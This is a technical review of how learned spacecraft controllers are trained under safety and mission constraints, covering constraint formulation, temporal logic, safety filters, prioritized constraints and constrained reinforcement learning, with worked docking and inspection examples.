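# Training spacecraft controllers under safety and mission constraints, and whether the constraints hold in new situations

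## Learned spacecraft controllers and the rules they must obey

A spacecraft controller is software that turns measurements (position, orientation, battery charge) into commands for thrusters, wheels and instruments. Engineers have traditionally derived controllers by hand from the equations of motion. In reinforcement learning, a program instead tries actions in a simulated mission, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts itself to collect more reward. The result is a policy, a learned rule that maps the spacecraft's observations to actions and is usually a neural network. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (Lu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 203 papers that apply reinforcement learning to space missions, only three of which report tests in orbit.

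Training a policy on reward alone does not ensure that it follows rules such as "do not collide" or "keep the battery alive". Engineers therefore add constraints, which are conditions on states, actions or accumulated cost that the controller must meet even when breaking them would earn more reward. Ensuring that these constraints still hold in situations absent from training is a separate and harder problem.

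### Why decisions move on board

*Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions*, a NASA paper, calculates the one-way delay of a radio signal as the distance divided by the speed of light. At 180 million kilometres the delay is ten minutes, so even if an operator responds to a fault as soon as they see it, the command reaches the spacecraft twenty minutes after the fault occurred. In *Autonomous Spacecraft Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, the University of Maryland's MLDS Lab gives this delay as a reason for autonomy. The lab works on flight near small bodies such as asteroids, where the motion is chaotic and a spacecraft has to avoid collisions and save fuel while it gathers data.

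About every two years, the Sun comes between Earth and Mars, and charged particles from the Sun can corrupt signals in either direction. NASA JPL's *Mars in a Minute* (2024) explains that a spacecraft can resend lost science data later, but a partial command could confuse it. Engineers therefore stop sending commands during this period. In 2019 they stopped from 28 August to 7 September, according to NASA JPL's *What's Mars Solar Conjunction, and Why Does It Matter?*, and the spacecraft kept collecting data throughout.

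Close to Earth, the number of decisions matters far more than the delay. The number of active satellites rose from fewer than 2,000 at the start of 2019 to 15,711 in June 2026 (Space Daily, 2026). In its annual report on the space environment, the European Space Agency (ESA, 2026) finds a significant risk of conjunctions, or close approaches, in the most used orbits. SpaceX (2026) told the US communications regulator that between December 2025 and May 2026 its Starlink satellites made 207,152 propulsive manoeuvres to avoid collisions, or more than 1,100 a day. Pultarova (2026) puts the total for a full year above 355,000.

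A satellite can also run a fixed rule, or a program that solves an optimisation problem afresh at each step, so none of this proves that the onboard software has to be a learned policy. The arguments for learning are mostly speed and adaptation. A learned policy takes little computation to run, not counting the computation used to train it. Lu and colleagues cite an image-scheduling policy that takes about 10 milliseconds per decision. They also cite a comparison on station-keeping (holding a satellite in its assigned orbit) in which the trained policies ran faster and succeeded more often than the conventional optimiser, though the optimiser used less fuel in the trials where it succeeded.

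Older autonomous planners could already revise a plan in flight. According to Ornik's *Safety-Constrained and Efficient Learning for Resilient Autonomous Space Systems*, the summary of a project from a 2018 NASA call, they lacked any formal treatment of safety constraints and unexpected situations. A human supervisor had to resolve such problems ad hoc. Communication delays, blackouts and large numbers of spacecraft all make this supervision less effective, so a spacecraft that makes its own decisions must also apply the rules on board.

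### What a policy may control

Learned spacecraft controllers make a wide range of decisions. Among the studies that Lu and colleagues compare, one policy sets the current through magnetorquers, electromagnets that turn a satellite by acting against Earth's magnetic field. A rendezvous policy picks one of 27 combinations of thrust along three axes. A station-keeping policy chooses the direction, start time and length of each burn. In Earth observation, a policy decides which image request to serve next, or whether to stop and charge the battery.

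Other policies control the actuators only indirectly. Some tune the gains of a conventional guidance law during a landing, and others give an optimiser a first guess from which it computes the trajectory. The optimiser still checks that trajectory against its own limits, whereas the mistakes of a policy that commands torque or thrust directly will reach the spacecraft unless designers add a separate safeguard.

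### The decision problem in symbols

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). Take a chaser spacecraft that has to dock with a target.

- The state $s$ describes the situation at one moment: here, the chaser's position and velocity relative to the target.
- The action $a$ is what the controller chooses, such as a thrust.
- The transition law $P(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, and not on the earlier history.
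- The reward $r_t$ is the number the program receives after step $t$, for instance a bonus for docking minus a charge for propellant.
- The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of choosing each action in each state.

An episode is one run of the task, from a starting state $s_0$ to its end after $H$ steps. The simulator draws the starting state from a distribution $\rho_0$. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

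$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s_0 \sim \rho_0,\; \pi,\; P}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps ahead counts about 37% as much as the same reward now. In tasks with no fixed end, a value below 1 also keeps the sum of discounted rewards finite.

If a docking has a deadline, the state should include the time remaining, because the right thrust depends on it. A real spacecraft has sensor readings rather than the true state, so many policies work from an observation $o_t$ or a history of observations. This version of the model is called a partially observable MDP.

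The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the starting states in $\rho_0$ and over whatever $P$ produces. Many of the problems described later start with this averaging, because a bad outcome in a rare state lowers the average only slightly, and a state that training never reaches does not affect it at all. A policy's training distribution is the range and frequency of starting states, dynamics, faults and tasks that it encounters in training.

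### Training in simulation

Two algorithms recur in this literature. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which alternates between collecting experience with the current policy and improving the policy on that experience. PPO clips the objective to discourage large changes in a single update. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) introduced soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses stored experience. SAC trains the policy to earn reward while acting as randomly as possible, so that it keeps exploring.

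Both algorithms need a great deal of experience. Schulman and colleagues trained theirs for a million steps on each of seven simulated robot tasks, and Haarnoja and colleagues note that even relatively simple tasks can take millions of steps. At one decision every ten seconds, a million steps would take about 116 days of flight, and for much of that time a half-trained policy would fire the thrusters more or less at random. Engineers therefore train in a simulator, where a crash does no damage and a computer can run many missions at once.

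The drawback of training in simulation is that the policy learns the simulator's transition law, $P_{\text{sim}}$, which never exactly matches the real spacecraft's, $P_{\text{real}}$. For example, the simulator may model fuel slosh incorrectly or have a thruster that responds slightly faster than the real one. Most policies also stop learning at launch, so a mismatch that matters in orbit keeps affecting the policy until someone on the ground trains and uploads a new network.

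### Constraints and objectives

Suppose the docking mission should save both fuel and time. A designer can add the two into one cost,

$$w_m \cdot (\text{fuel used}) + w_t \cdot (\text{time taken}),$$

where the weights set a rate of exchange. If a kilogram of propellant is worth two hours, then an approach that saves three kilograms and arrives four hours late is a good bargain. Fuel and time are objectives: more of one can pay for less of the other.

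The distance between the spacecraft and the target vehicle must stay above a safe minimum at every step until the final docking approach, no matter how much propellant a violation would save. Including collisions in the sum as another penalty turns this requirement into a trade-off. If the penalty is 1,000 points per collision, a policy that collides once in a thousand episodes loses an average of one point per episode, which it can recover by using slightly less propellant.

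Propellant can be both something to save and a hard constraint, since the tank holds only so much. Lu and colleagues list resource limits, on power, memory, propellant and communication time, separately from safety conditions such as keep-out zones and forbidden pointing directions. The distinction is useful because the consequences of violating them differ. A satellite that fills its onboard memory loses some images, but pointing a sensitive telescope at the Sun may ruin the instrument.

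### Five kinds of novelty

A situation is novel if its state, dynamics, faults, hazards or task fall outside the training distribution. A controller may cope with one kind of novelty and fail at another.

| Kind of novelty | What differs from training | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar starting state | $s_0$ lies outside the range of $\rho_0$ | The chaser begins its approach faster than in any training episode |
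| Changed dynamics | The transition law $P$ | The spacecraft has captured a piece of debris and now turns more slowly |
| Faulty sensor or actuator | The observation no longer matches the state, or the applied action no longer matches the command | A reaction wheel, which turns the spacecraft by spinning, delivers 60% of the torque |
| Hazard that no constraint mentions | The set of things that can do harm | An object missing from the catalogue crosses the orbit |
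| New task | The reward $r$, or the goal behind it | A policy for docking has to inspect the target from all sides |

Novelty is always relative to a particular training run. Lu and colleagues give a standard model of actuator faults which, for a single axis, reads

$$u_{\text{applied}} = (1 - e)\,u_{\text{commanded}} + u_{\text{bias}}.$$

Here $e$ is the share of effectiveness lost and $u_{\text{bias}}$ is a torque that appears without any command. A wheel with $e = 0.4$ is a novel fault for a policy that trained only on healthy wheels, but not for one whose training covered every value of $e$ up to 0.5. We treat such faults separately from other changes in dynamics because some designs pass the policy an estimate of $e$ from a diagnosis module, and that estimate can be wrong. In a sensor fault, the physics is the same as in training, and the policy reacts correctly to the state it is given,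 but the spacecraft is not in that state.

Hazards that no constraint covers are hard to address because more training under the same rules does not help. SpaceX describes a gap of one day to several weeks after a launch, between the end of the required collision screening and the new satellites' entry into the catalogue. A rule to keep clear of every catalogued object does not cover satellites in that gap, even if a controller follows it perfectly. Small debris poses the same problem on a larger scale. ESA estimates that there are 1.2 million objects between 1 and 10 centimetres, based on a statistical model rather than a catalogue.

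### Three questions about compliance

When a paper reports that a learned controller is safe, the claim can answer any of three questions.

To test whether a policy obeys a constraint on its own, researchers can run it with every protective component switched off and count the violations. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Reorientation with Pointing Keep-Out Constraint* (2026) uses SAC to train a policy that turns a spacecraft to a new orientation while avoiding one forbidden zone. The policy learned to go around the zone but still broke the constraint in some of the randomised test runs, which Lu and colleagues describe as a reason to add a protective layer.

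A safety filter checks each continuous command from the policy and changes it if it is unsafe; aerospace papers call this runtime assurance. The policy and filter together can have a clean record even if the policy often issues dangerous commands. Lu and colleagues insist that the credit belongs to the complete system. The filter may also fail in new situations, because it typically relies on its own model of the dynamics and an estimate of the state. A fault that causes errors in the policy may therefore cause errors in the filter at the same time.

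Software needs a principle such as "do not collide" expressed as a number, which may not fully capture the principle. SpaceX states that its satellites manoeuvre when the probability of collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, and it gives the industry standard as 1 in 10,000. At a probability of 1 in 100,000, a Starlink satellite moves and a satellite following the standard stays where it is, though both operators would say they mean to avoid collisions. The calculated probability also depends on orbit predictions published by other operators, and SpaceX complains that some of these understate their uncertainty. Given such data, a controller can satisfy its threshold at every step and still be on course for another satellite. A test that only checks the controller against the threshold would pass it.

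## Writing a principle as a constraint

A principle such as "do not collide" becomes a constraint once someone chooses a quantity to measure, a bound on it, and the times when the bound applies. Papers on learned spacecraft control usually write the constraint as a function of the state that is zero or positive while the spacecraft obeys the rule and negative when it does not. The function's value is the margin. For a rule about distance, a margin of 3 means the spacecraft is 3 metres from breaking the rule.

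### Limits and budgets

Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues (2024), in *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection*, trained a policy to fly one spacecraft around another and inspect its surface. They set nine safety rules and gave each one first as a sentence and then as a formula. Four of them are:

| Rule in words | Formula | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Do not collide with the target | $\lVert p \rVert - (r_1 + r_2) \ge 0$ | $\lVert p \rVert$ is the distance between centres; the radii are 5 m and 10 m |
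| Keep the battery charged | $E - E_{\min} \ge 0$ | $E_{\min}$ = 1 kJ |
| Do not point the sensor near the Sun | $\theta - \alpha/2 - \beta \ge 0$ | Field of view $\alpha$ = 60°, buffer $\beta$ = 10°, so $\theta$ must be at least 40° |
| Do not drift into the target after losing thrust | $\min_{0 \le t \le T} \lVert p_{\text{drift}}(t) \rVert - (r_1 + r_2) \ge 0$ | $T$ = 500 s |

All four are limits on the state. The last one covers future motion, but the present position and velocity determine the whole drift, so the present state is enough to evaluate it. It also adds a 500-second limit that was not in the sentence. That is about a twelfth of an orbit, and a drift that ends in a collision after 501 seconds satisfies the formula.

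A limit on the action is the simplest constraint to write and enforce. For example, the principle "Do not demand more than the thrusters can give" becomes $|F_x| \le 1$ newton, with the same limit on the other two axes. Software can clip any larger command before it reaches the thruster.

A budget limits a total over time. In a constrained Markov decision process, the policy maximises its expected reward while keeping an expected accumulated cost below a budget $b$:

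$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} c_t\right] \le b$$

For "use no more than 10 kg of propellant", $c_t$ is the propellant burned in step $t$ and $b$ is 10 kg. Lu and colleagues suggest such budgets for propellant, heat, actuator use and pointing, but warn that the bound does not rule out violations in individual runs. A policy that burns 2 kg in half its runs and 18 kg in the other half meets this budget because it averages 10 kg. If the tank holds only 10 kg, the designer should instead add the remaining propellant to the state and require it to stay above zero, which turns the budget into a limit on the state.

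A constraint can also bound the probability of a violation. *Verifiable Mission Planning For Space Operations* (2025) counts a policy as feasible if the spacecraft stays safe with probability at least $1-\delta$ from its starting state. Individual runs can still fail, with a probability of at most $\delta$, which the designer chooses.

### Rules about order

The rule "after imaging, dump momentum before the wheels saturate" concerns a sequence of events, so a single snapshot of the state cannot show whether the spacecraft has followed it. Reaction wheels absorb the small outside torques on a spacecraft by spinning faster, and they saturate when they reach top speed and can absorb no more. To dump momentum, the spacecraft slows the wheels while thrusters or magnetorquers keep it from turning.

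Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for such rules. It starts from propositions, statements that are either true or false at each step, such as "the camera is taking an image". The usual connectives join them: $\neg$ (not), $\wedge$ (and), $\vee$ (or) and $\rightarrow$ (if, then). Reed, Schaub and Lahijanian (2024), in *Shielded Deep Reinforcement Learning for Complex Spacecraft Tasking*, use four operators for time:

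- $\mathcal{X}p$ ("next"): $p$ is true at the next step.
- $\mathcal{F}p$ ("eventually"): $p$ is true now or at some later step.
- $\mathcal{G}p$ ("globally"): $p$ is true now and at every later step.
- $p\,\mathcal{U}\,q$ ("until"): $q$ becomes true at some step, and $p$ is true at every step before that.

Their safety rule for an Earth-imaging satellite is $\mathcal{G}\,\neg(p_1 \vee p_2)$, where $p_1$ means the battery is below 20% and $p_2$ means the wheels are above 80% of their maximum speed. Their simplest task is $\mathcal{F}p_0$, where $p_0$ is true when the satellite images the target while pointing accurately and turning slowly enough. Nesting the operators sets the order of tasks. For example, $\mathcal{F}(A \wedge \mathcal{X}\mathcal{F}B)$ means "take an image in mode A, and later one in mode B".

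The momentum rule can be written as

$$\mathcal{G}\big(\text{image} \rightarrow \mathcal{X}(\neg\text{saturated}\;\,\mathcal{U}\;\,\text{dump})\big).$$

Whenever the satellite takes an image, the wheels must stay unsaturated from the next step until a dump occurs. Writing the rule this way settles two points that the sentence left open. The dump must happen even if the wheels never approach saturation, because "until" requires its second part to come true. The satellite may also take several images before a single dump. If the engineers meant one dump per image, they need $(\neg\text{saturated} \wedge \neg\text{image})\;\mathcal{U}\;\text{dump}$ inside the brackets.

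Although a flight log is enough to establish that the reaction wheels saturated too early, it can't rule out a future momentum dump, because the dump could still come after the log ends. If the dump has a deadline, a log that runs past the deadline is enough to check whether it happened in time. Signal temporal logic (STL) can express such deadlines because it attaches time intervals to its operators. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) applies STL to a simulated rendezvous in which the spacecraft has to reach one of two intermediate regions between seconds 7 and 8, reach the goal between seconds 14 and 15, and avoid an obstacle throughout.

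A policy that observes only the present state cannot follow a rule that depends on the past. Reed and colleagues therefore convert each formula into an automaton, a small state machine that changes state as parts of the formula come true. They give the policy the automaton's state as an additional observation. A task of five images in alternating modes, together with the safety rule, needs seven automaton states.

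### Why a braking distance belongs in the constraint

The admissible set contains every state in which all the stated constraints hold. With constraint functions $\varphi_1, \dots, \varphi_M$,

$$S_\varphi = \{\, s : \varphi_i(s) \ge 0 \ \text{ for all } i \,\}.$$

Suppose a 12 kg spacecraft with a 1-newton thruster moves towards a wall at 1 m/s. It can brake at $a = 1/12 \approx 0.083$ m/s², so it needs $v^2/2a = 6$ metres to stop. When it is 5 metres from the wall, it has not hit anything and its state is admissible, but no command can prevent the collision.

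The control-invariant set leaves such states out. It contains only the states from which some available sequence of actions keeps the system admissible from then on. For the wall, these are the states with

$$v \le \sqrt{2ad},$$

which at 5 metres allows about 0.91 m/s. Outside this set every sequence of actions ends in a violation, so a controller can stay admissible for good only by staying in the control-invariant set at every step. Dunlap and colleagues rewrote their collision rule for this reason. The version that their safety filter enforces compares the closing speed with $\sqrt{2a_{\max}(\lVert p \rVert - r_1 - r_2)}$.

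The braking acceleration has to be one that the spacecraft can achieve in the worst case. *Current state of the multi-agent multi-view experimental and digital twin rendezvous (MMEDR-Autonomous)* (2026) uses the formula

$$a_m = \frac{F_{\max}}{m} - 3n^2 r_m - 2n v_m,$$

where $r_m$ and $v_m$ are the largest distance and speed allowed and $n$ is the target's mean motion, the angle in radians that it covers along its orbit each second. The subtracted terms are accelerations that come from orbital motion and may work against the thruster. With $n$ = 0.001027, the 12 kg spacecraft at 10 km and 10 m/s can count on only about 0.031 of its 0.083 m/s².

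Some published definitions are less strict. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) requires only that some action leads to an admissible next state. The spacecraft 5 metres from the wall passes that test because it is still 4 metres away a second later. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021) requires the state to remain in the safe set at all later times, which is the condition needed in the braking example.

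### A speed limit for docking

Hamilton and colleagues trained policies on a docking task in which a chaser starts at rest, 100 to 150 metres from its target. The coordinates are centred on the target and turn with its orbit: $x$ points away from Earth, $y$ along the direction of travel and $z$ out of the orbital plane. The Clohessy–Wiltshire equations, a linear approximation for two spacecraft close together on a circular orbit, describe the motion:

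$$\ddot{x} = 3n^2x + 2n\dot{y} + \frac{F_x}{m}, \qquad \ddot{y} = -2n\dot{x} + \frac{F_y}{m}, \qquad \ddot{z} = -n^2z + \frac{F_z}{m}$$

The chaser has a mass $m$ of 12 kg and can thrust with up to 1 newton along each axis. The mean motion is again 0.001027 rad/s, or one orbit about every 102 minutes.

The principle is that a chaser should slow down as it approaches. As a constraint on the speed $v$ at distance $d$, it reads

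$$\varphi(s) = 0.2 + c\,d - v \ge 0, \qquad c = 2n = 0.002054 \text{ per second}.$$

| Distance $d$ | Speed limit, $0.2 + c\,d$ | Alternative limit, $0.2 + c\,(d - 20)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 150 m | 0.51 m/s | 0.47 m/s |
| 100 m | 0.41 m/s | 0.36 m/s |
| 20 m | 0.24 m/s | 0.20 m/s |

The middle column shows the published limit, which is much stricter than braking alone would require. At 150 metres, a chaser moving at 4.6 m/s could still stop 20 metres from the target. In the later inspection paper, Dunlap and colleagues justify a limit of the same form by saying that it lowers the risk of a high-speed collision and the risk if something fails.

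The simulation counts a chaser as docked if it comes within 20 metres of the target at less than 0.2 m/s, and as crashed if it arrives faster. But the speed limit at 20 metres is 0.24 m/s, so a chaser that arrives at 0.22 m/s can obey the limit at every step and still count as crashed. This happens because the limit falls to 0.2 m/s only at the target's centre, while the docking region begins 20 metres out. Measuring distance from the edge of that region, as in the right-hand column, fixes the mismatch.

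A safety filter that enforces the published limit would allow this chaser to arrive at 0.24 m/s. The reward penalizes crashing, so training discourages such arrivals, but no constraint forbids them. The thruster could slow the chaser to 0.2 m/s in half a second.

The docking test checks distance and speed but not direction, so a chaser drifting past the target at 19 metres and 0.1 m/s counts as docked. This simplification is reasonable in a study that compares training methods, but passing the test does not show that a policy can bring two docking ports together.

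Mathematical proof does not close gaps of this kind by itself. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) uses a docking limit of the same form and proves that every trajectory starting inside a given region obeys it at every future step. The limit's slope is 0.5 per second instead of 0.002, so the same formula would allow 10.2 m/s at 20 metres. The proof shows that the controller keeps to the limit, but engineers must still judge whether the limit is sensible. A second proof covers docking itself, showing that from each mission starting state the chaser comes within a tolerance on both distance and speed, and stays there. If Hamilton and colleagues' constraint had covered the docking condition in this way, the arrival at 0.22 m/s would have violated it.

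Hand-written flight software can have the same problem. After NASA lost its Mars Observer probe, engineers simulated a propellant leak as one possible cause. NASA's *Mars Observer Inappropriate Fault Protection Response Following Contingency Mode Entry* (1994) reports that such a leak could have set the spacecraft turning, and that the fault protection would then have blocked all momentum dumping and kept the spacecraft from stabilising itself.

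### Why mission success is harder to write

Most safety rules specify a condition to avoid, whereas success is often a matter of degree. In the inspection task, the policy should inspect nearly all of the target's surface and use little fuel. Dunlap and colleagues combine these aims with several others in a nine-term reward. Inspecting the whole surface adds 1 point, and each metre per second of velocity change subtracts 0.02 points, so 1 m/s of manoeuvring cancels the reward for inspecting 2% of the surface. No principle of spacecraft inspection determines that rate, and a designer who chose 1% or 5% would get a different policy that is equally defensible.

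The policy is also penalized for using fuel from its first decision, but an inspection takes about 3,000 seconds, or 300 decisions, to complete. Early in training, some of Dunlap and colleagues' agents left the permitted area, which ended the episode, instead of incurring more fuel penalties. Leaving was penalized too, but a small reward for every step spent in the simulation discouraged this more effectively. Reed and colleagues had a similar problem with their five-image task. When the policy was rewarded only for completing the whole sequence, 38.9% of its runs ended in the loss of the spacecraft; with rewards for intermediate steps, 1.4% did.

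A spacecraft's success at its task can also conflict with its survival. Reed and colleagues trained one policy on a simple imaging task alone and another on the same task with the battery and wheel limits. They tested each policy in 1,000 simulations, without a shield to correct its actions.

| Training specification | Completed the task | Broke a safety limit | Lost the spacecraft |
|---|---|---|---|
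| Task only | 99.6% | 27.1% | 3.4% |
| Task and safety limits | 99.0% | 3.5% | 0% |

Here the conflict was mostly avoidable, and adding the safety limits barely reduced the number of completed tasks. Other conflicts are real. If a probe interrupts the engine burn that should put it into orbit around a planet, it may avoid damage but fly past the planet and lose its mission. Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *Fault Protection* (1995) describes the main purpose of fault protection as putting the spacecraft into a safe state in which it can receive commands, "except during critical event periods". A NASA design principle requires fault protection to try to complete, on time, activities that the mission depends on and the ground cannot assist. Whether survival or the task comes first thus depends on the phase of the mission, so a formula that ignores the phase will sometimes be wrong.

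### Ranking constraints that conflict

Safety rules can also partly conflict. On the inspection spacecraft, the sensor and the solar panels face the same way. The sensor has to stay at least 40° from the Sun, and the panels produce power only within 90° of it, so the battery can charge only when they point between 40° and 90° from the Sun.

One way to handle conflicts is to let the filter violate a constraint but penalise the violation. In the inspection study, a shortfall $\delta_i$ in constraint $i$ adds $w_i\delta_i^2$ to the quantity the filter minimises. A related paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Scalable Multiagent Spacecraft Inspection* (2024), explains that a large weight $w_i$ should allow a violation only when it is absolutely necessary. Dunlap and colleagues gave every constraint except collision avoidance a weight of $10^{12}$. The agents that trained and flew with the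 filter violated at least one constraint in about 0.2% of time steps, but they never violated the collision constraint.

This ranking has only two levels, because all the constraints that may be violated share one weight. The violated constraints were the speed limits, which Dunlap and colleagues consider low priorities, but also the temperature limit. Adjusting the weights can change which constraints are violated, but the weighted shortfalls are in different units, so the designer has to find numbers that produce the intended order in every situation.

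*Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) compares weighting constraints with ranking them in a strict order. In the simulation, a vehicle has to reach a goal along a lane that runs through a forbidden region, so it must either leave the lane or enter the region. With the same weight on both rules, the vehicle reached the goal in all 20 runs. However, it broke the higher-priority rule in all 20 when that rule was to avoid the forbidden region, and in 11 when it was to stay in the lane. With a strict order, it reached the goal every time and broke only the lower-priority rule. Separately tuned weights did equally well, but the researchers had to change them whenever they reversed the order.

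They also varied the rank of the task. When progress towards the goal ranked last, the vehicle could obey both rules by standing still. This is possible only where the dynamics allow the vehicle to rest safely, as they do in the docking task. If $x$, $z$ and all velocities are zero, every acceleration in the Clohessy–Wiltshire equations is also zero, so a chaser can sit 100 metres behind its target indefinitely without using fuel, obeying the speed limit but never docking.

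Arnström and Garofalo (2025), in *Prioritized Constraints in Optimization-Based Control*, give strict ranking a general form. Let $Z_1$ be the set of actions that satisfy the higher constraint, and let $V_2(z)$ measure how far an action $z$ violates the lower one. The controller then chooses from

$$\arg\min_{z \in Z_1} V_2(z),$$

the actions that meet the higher constraint and violate the lower one least. If some action satisfies both, the result is simply the set of actions that do. With more constraints, the controller repeats the step down the list. For constraints made of linear inequalities, this always yields an answer as long as some action meets the top constraint. The common division into hard and soft constraints is the case with two levels.

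When the controller cannot satisfy even the top constraint, it needs a fallback that engineers chose in advance. Reed and colleagues' simpler shields take the action most likely to return the spacecraft to the safe set. Dunlap and colleagues' 2021 docking paper arranges fallbacks in stages. Plan A is the normal controller, and Plan B is a filter that corrects it from moment to moment. Plan C hands control to a backup for longer, for instance to steer the chaser onto an ellipse around the target that it can follow without fuel. Plan D tries to prevent the loss of the spacecraft, for example by pointing the solar panels at the Sun and the antenna at Earth.

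### Checks before training

Hamilton and colleagues print the thrust range of their chaser as ±1 m/s², but their equations divide it by the mass, so it must be a force in newtons. Taken literally, the printed unit gives the chaser twelve times its real thrust. In the 2021 docking paper by Dunlap and colleagues, the same error affects a proof. They calculate that a control effort of 0.286 m/s² is enough to make their speed limit control-invariant out to 10 km. They compare this with a maximum thrust of 1 newton, which gives a 12 kg spacecraft only 0.083 m/s². With the units corrected, their condition holds out to about 2.9 km. The condition is a sufficient one, so the limit may still be control-invariant farther out, but the proof does not show it. The docking task of Hamilton and colleagues ends at 200 metres, where the same formula requires only 0.003 m/s².

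**Feasibility.** From each starting state, at least one sequence of actions should satisfy all the constraints together, including actuator limits. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* reports that an earlier analytical method met the timed rendezvous rule described above only by exceeding the spacecraft's actuator limits. Reed and colleagues found that shields allowing no risk never produced a safe action in their satellite model, and they accepted a 5% threshold instead. *Feasibility Analysis and Constraint Selection in Optimization-Based Controllers* (2025) warns that infeasible constraints can cause catastrophic failures and calls for methods that detect them and guide which ones to relax. Starting states also need checking. Dunlap and colleagues resampled the spacecraft's initial orientation until it broke no constraint.

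A constraint binds when it changes what the spacecraft does, and some constraints may never bind. The inspection task limits speed to 5 m/s along each axis, but agents trained without the filter never exceeded this. The same task also has a distance-dependent speed limit, which is stricter than 5 m/s anywhere within about 620 metres of the target. Episodes start at 50 to 100 metres, so the axis limits add almost nothing near the target. No agent broke the battery limit either, with or without the filter. The policies may have learned to protect the battery, or it may never have been in danger. Recording how close each run came to the limit and training again without the constraint both help to show which explanation is right.

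**Attempts to satisfy the formula while breaking the principle.** Reading a formula carefully is a weak test of its meaning. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people, some of them familiar with formal methods, whether sets of STL constraints would keep an agent safe and let it complete a task in a simple game. On average, participants judged 45% correctly, and they tended to accept constraints that did not work. Software does not protect against such mistakes. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) points out that a tool will apply a misunderstood LTL formula exactly as written.

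Running the formula on examples is better. Engineers can write short mission histories by hand, decide which ones are acceptable, and compare their decisions with the formula's results. For the momentum rule, one history should contain ten images and a single dump. Engineers can also reverse the reward and train a policy to cause the harm while obeying every constraint. In the docking task, the policy would be rewarded for crashing without exceeding the speed limit, and it could do so by arriving at 20 metres at 0.22 m/s.

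## Putting constraints into the training objective

Once a constraint is written as a formula, designers can build it into the objective that training maximises. The policy can still break the constraint, but it loses reward for doing so. Nothing blocks or corrects a bad command in flight, so any compliance these methods achieve comes from the policy itself.

### A fixed price for violations

A reward penalty subtracts a cost $c_t$, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, from the reward at every step:

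$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t \,(r_t - \lambda c_t)\right]$$

Suppose a chaser has to get past a keep-out zone, and $c_t$ is 1 at the step when it enters the zone and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the straight route through the zone earns 10 points and incurs one violation. The detour incurs no violations but earns only 8 points because it burns more propellant. If $\lambda$ is below 2, the straight route scores higher, and a well-trained policy will enter the zone in every episode.

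A very large weight fails for a different reason. Early in training, the policy cannot fly the detour accurately. If its attempts earn 3 points on average before the penalty and clip the zone half the time, they score $3 - \lambda/2$ on average, which is negative once $\lambda$ exceeds 6. Staying at the start scores 0. The policy may therefore learn to stay put before it learns to steer, and it then stops collecting the experience it needs to improve. *Spacecraft Safe Proximity Policy Based on Graph Neural Network Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes both failures: too small a penalty leaves the risks in place, while too large a penalty produces overcautious policies that may never fully explore the environment.

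In this example any weight between 2 and 6 works, but if the designer doubles all the rewards, the range becomes 4 to 12. For a reward with nine terms, like the one in Dunlap and colleagues' inspection task, designers can't work out the range from the formula, so they have to find it by training repeatedly. Even then they may fail, as reward shaping alone did in one attitude-control study.

### A budget with an adjustable price

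In a constrained Markov decision process, the designer chooses how much violation to accept, and training finds the price. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) credits the framework to Altman's work of 1999. Writing $J_R(\pi)$ for the expected return and $J_C(\pi)$ for the expected accumulated cost, the problem is

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le b.$$

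Reinforcement learning algorithms maximise a single quantity, so the constraint has to move into the objective. The Lagrangian does this with a multiplier $\kappa \ge 0$:

$$L(\pi, \kappa) = J_R(\pi) - \kappa\,\big(J_C(\pi) - b\big)$$

The goal of training is to find the policy that maximises $L$ when $\kappa$ takes the value that makes $L$ smallest. If a policy exceeds the budget, the bracket is positive, and $L$ falls without limit as $\kappa$ grows. If the policy is within the budget, the bracket is zero or negative, so $L$ is smallest at $\kappa = 0$, where it equals $J_R(\pi)$. The best policy is therefore the one with the highest return among those that meet the budget.

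Writing out the two sums shows how this relates to the fixed penalty:

$$L(\pi, \kappa) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t\,(r_t - \kappa c_t)\right] + \kappa b$$

The last term does not depend on the policy, so at any moment the policy trains on an ordinary penalty with weight $\kappa$. The program keeps adjusting that weight.

*Spacecraft Safe Proximity Policy Based on Graph Neural Network Safe Reinforcement Learning* combines this method with SAC. In its two-dimensional simulation, a service spacecraft flies to a point tens of metres from its target through drifting debris, which it detects only within a certain range. The cost $c_t$ is the number of obstacles closer than a safe distance at step $t$. Training repeats five steps:

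1. The policy acts in the simulator, and the program stores each state, action, reward, cost and next state.
2. Two networks learn to estimate $Q_r(s,a)$, the future reward after an action. The program uses the lower of the two estimates, because such networks tend to overestimate.
3. Another network learns to estimate $Q_c(s,a)$, the future cost after an action.
4. The program adjusts the policy towards actions with a higher $Q_r - \kappa Q_c$, while also rewarding randomness as SAC normally does.
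5. The program updates the multiplier by $\kappa \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \kappa + \eta\,(\bar{Q}_c - b)\big)$, where $\bar{Q}_c$ is the average estimated cost and $\eta$ is a step size.

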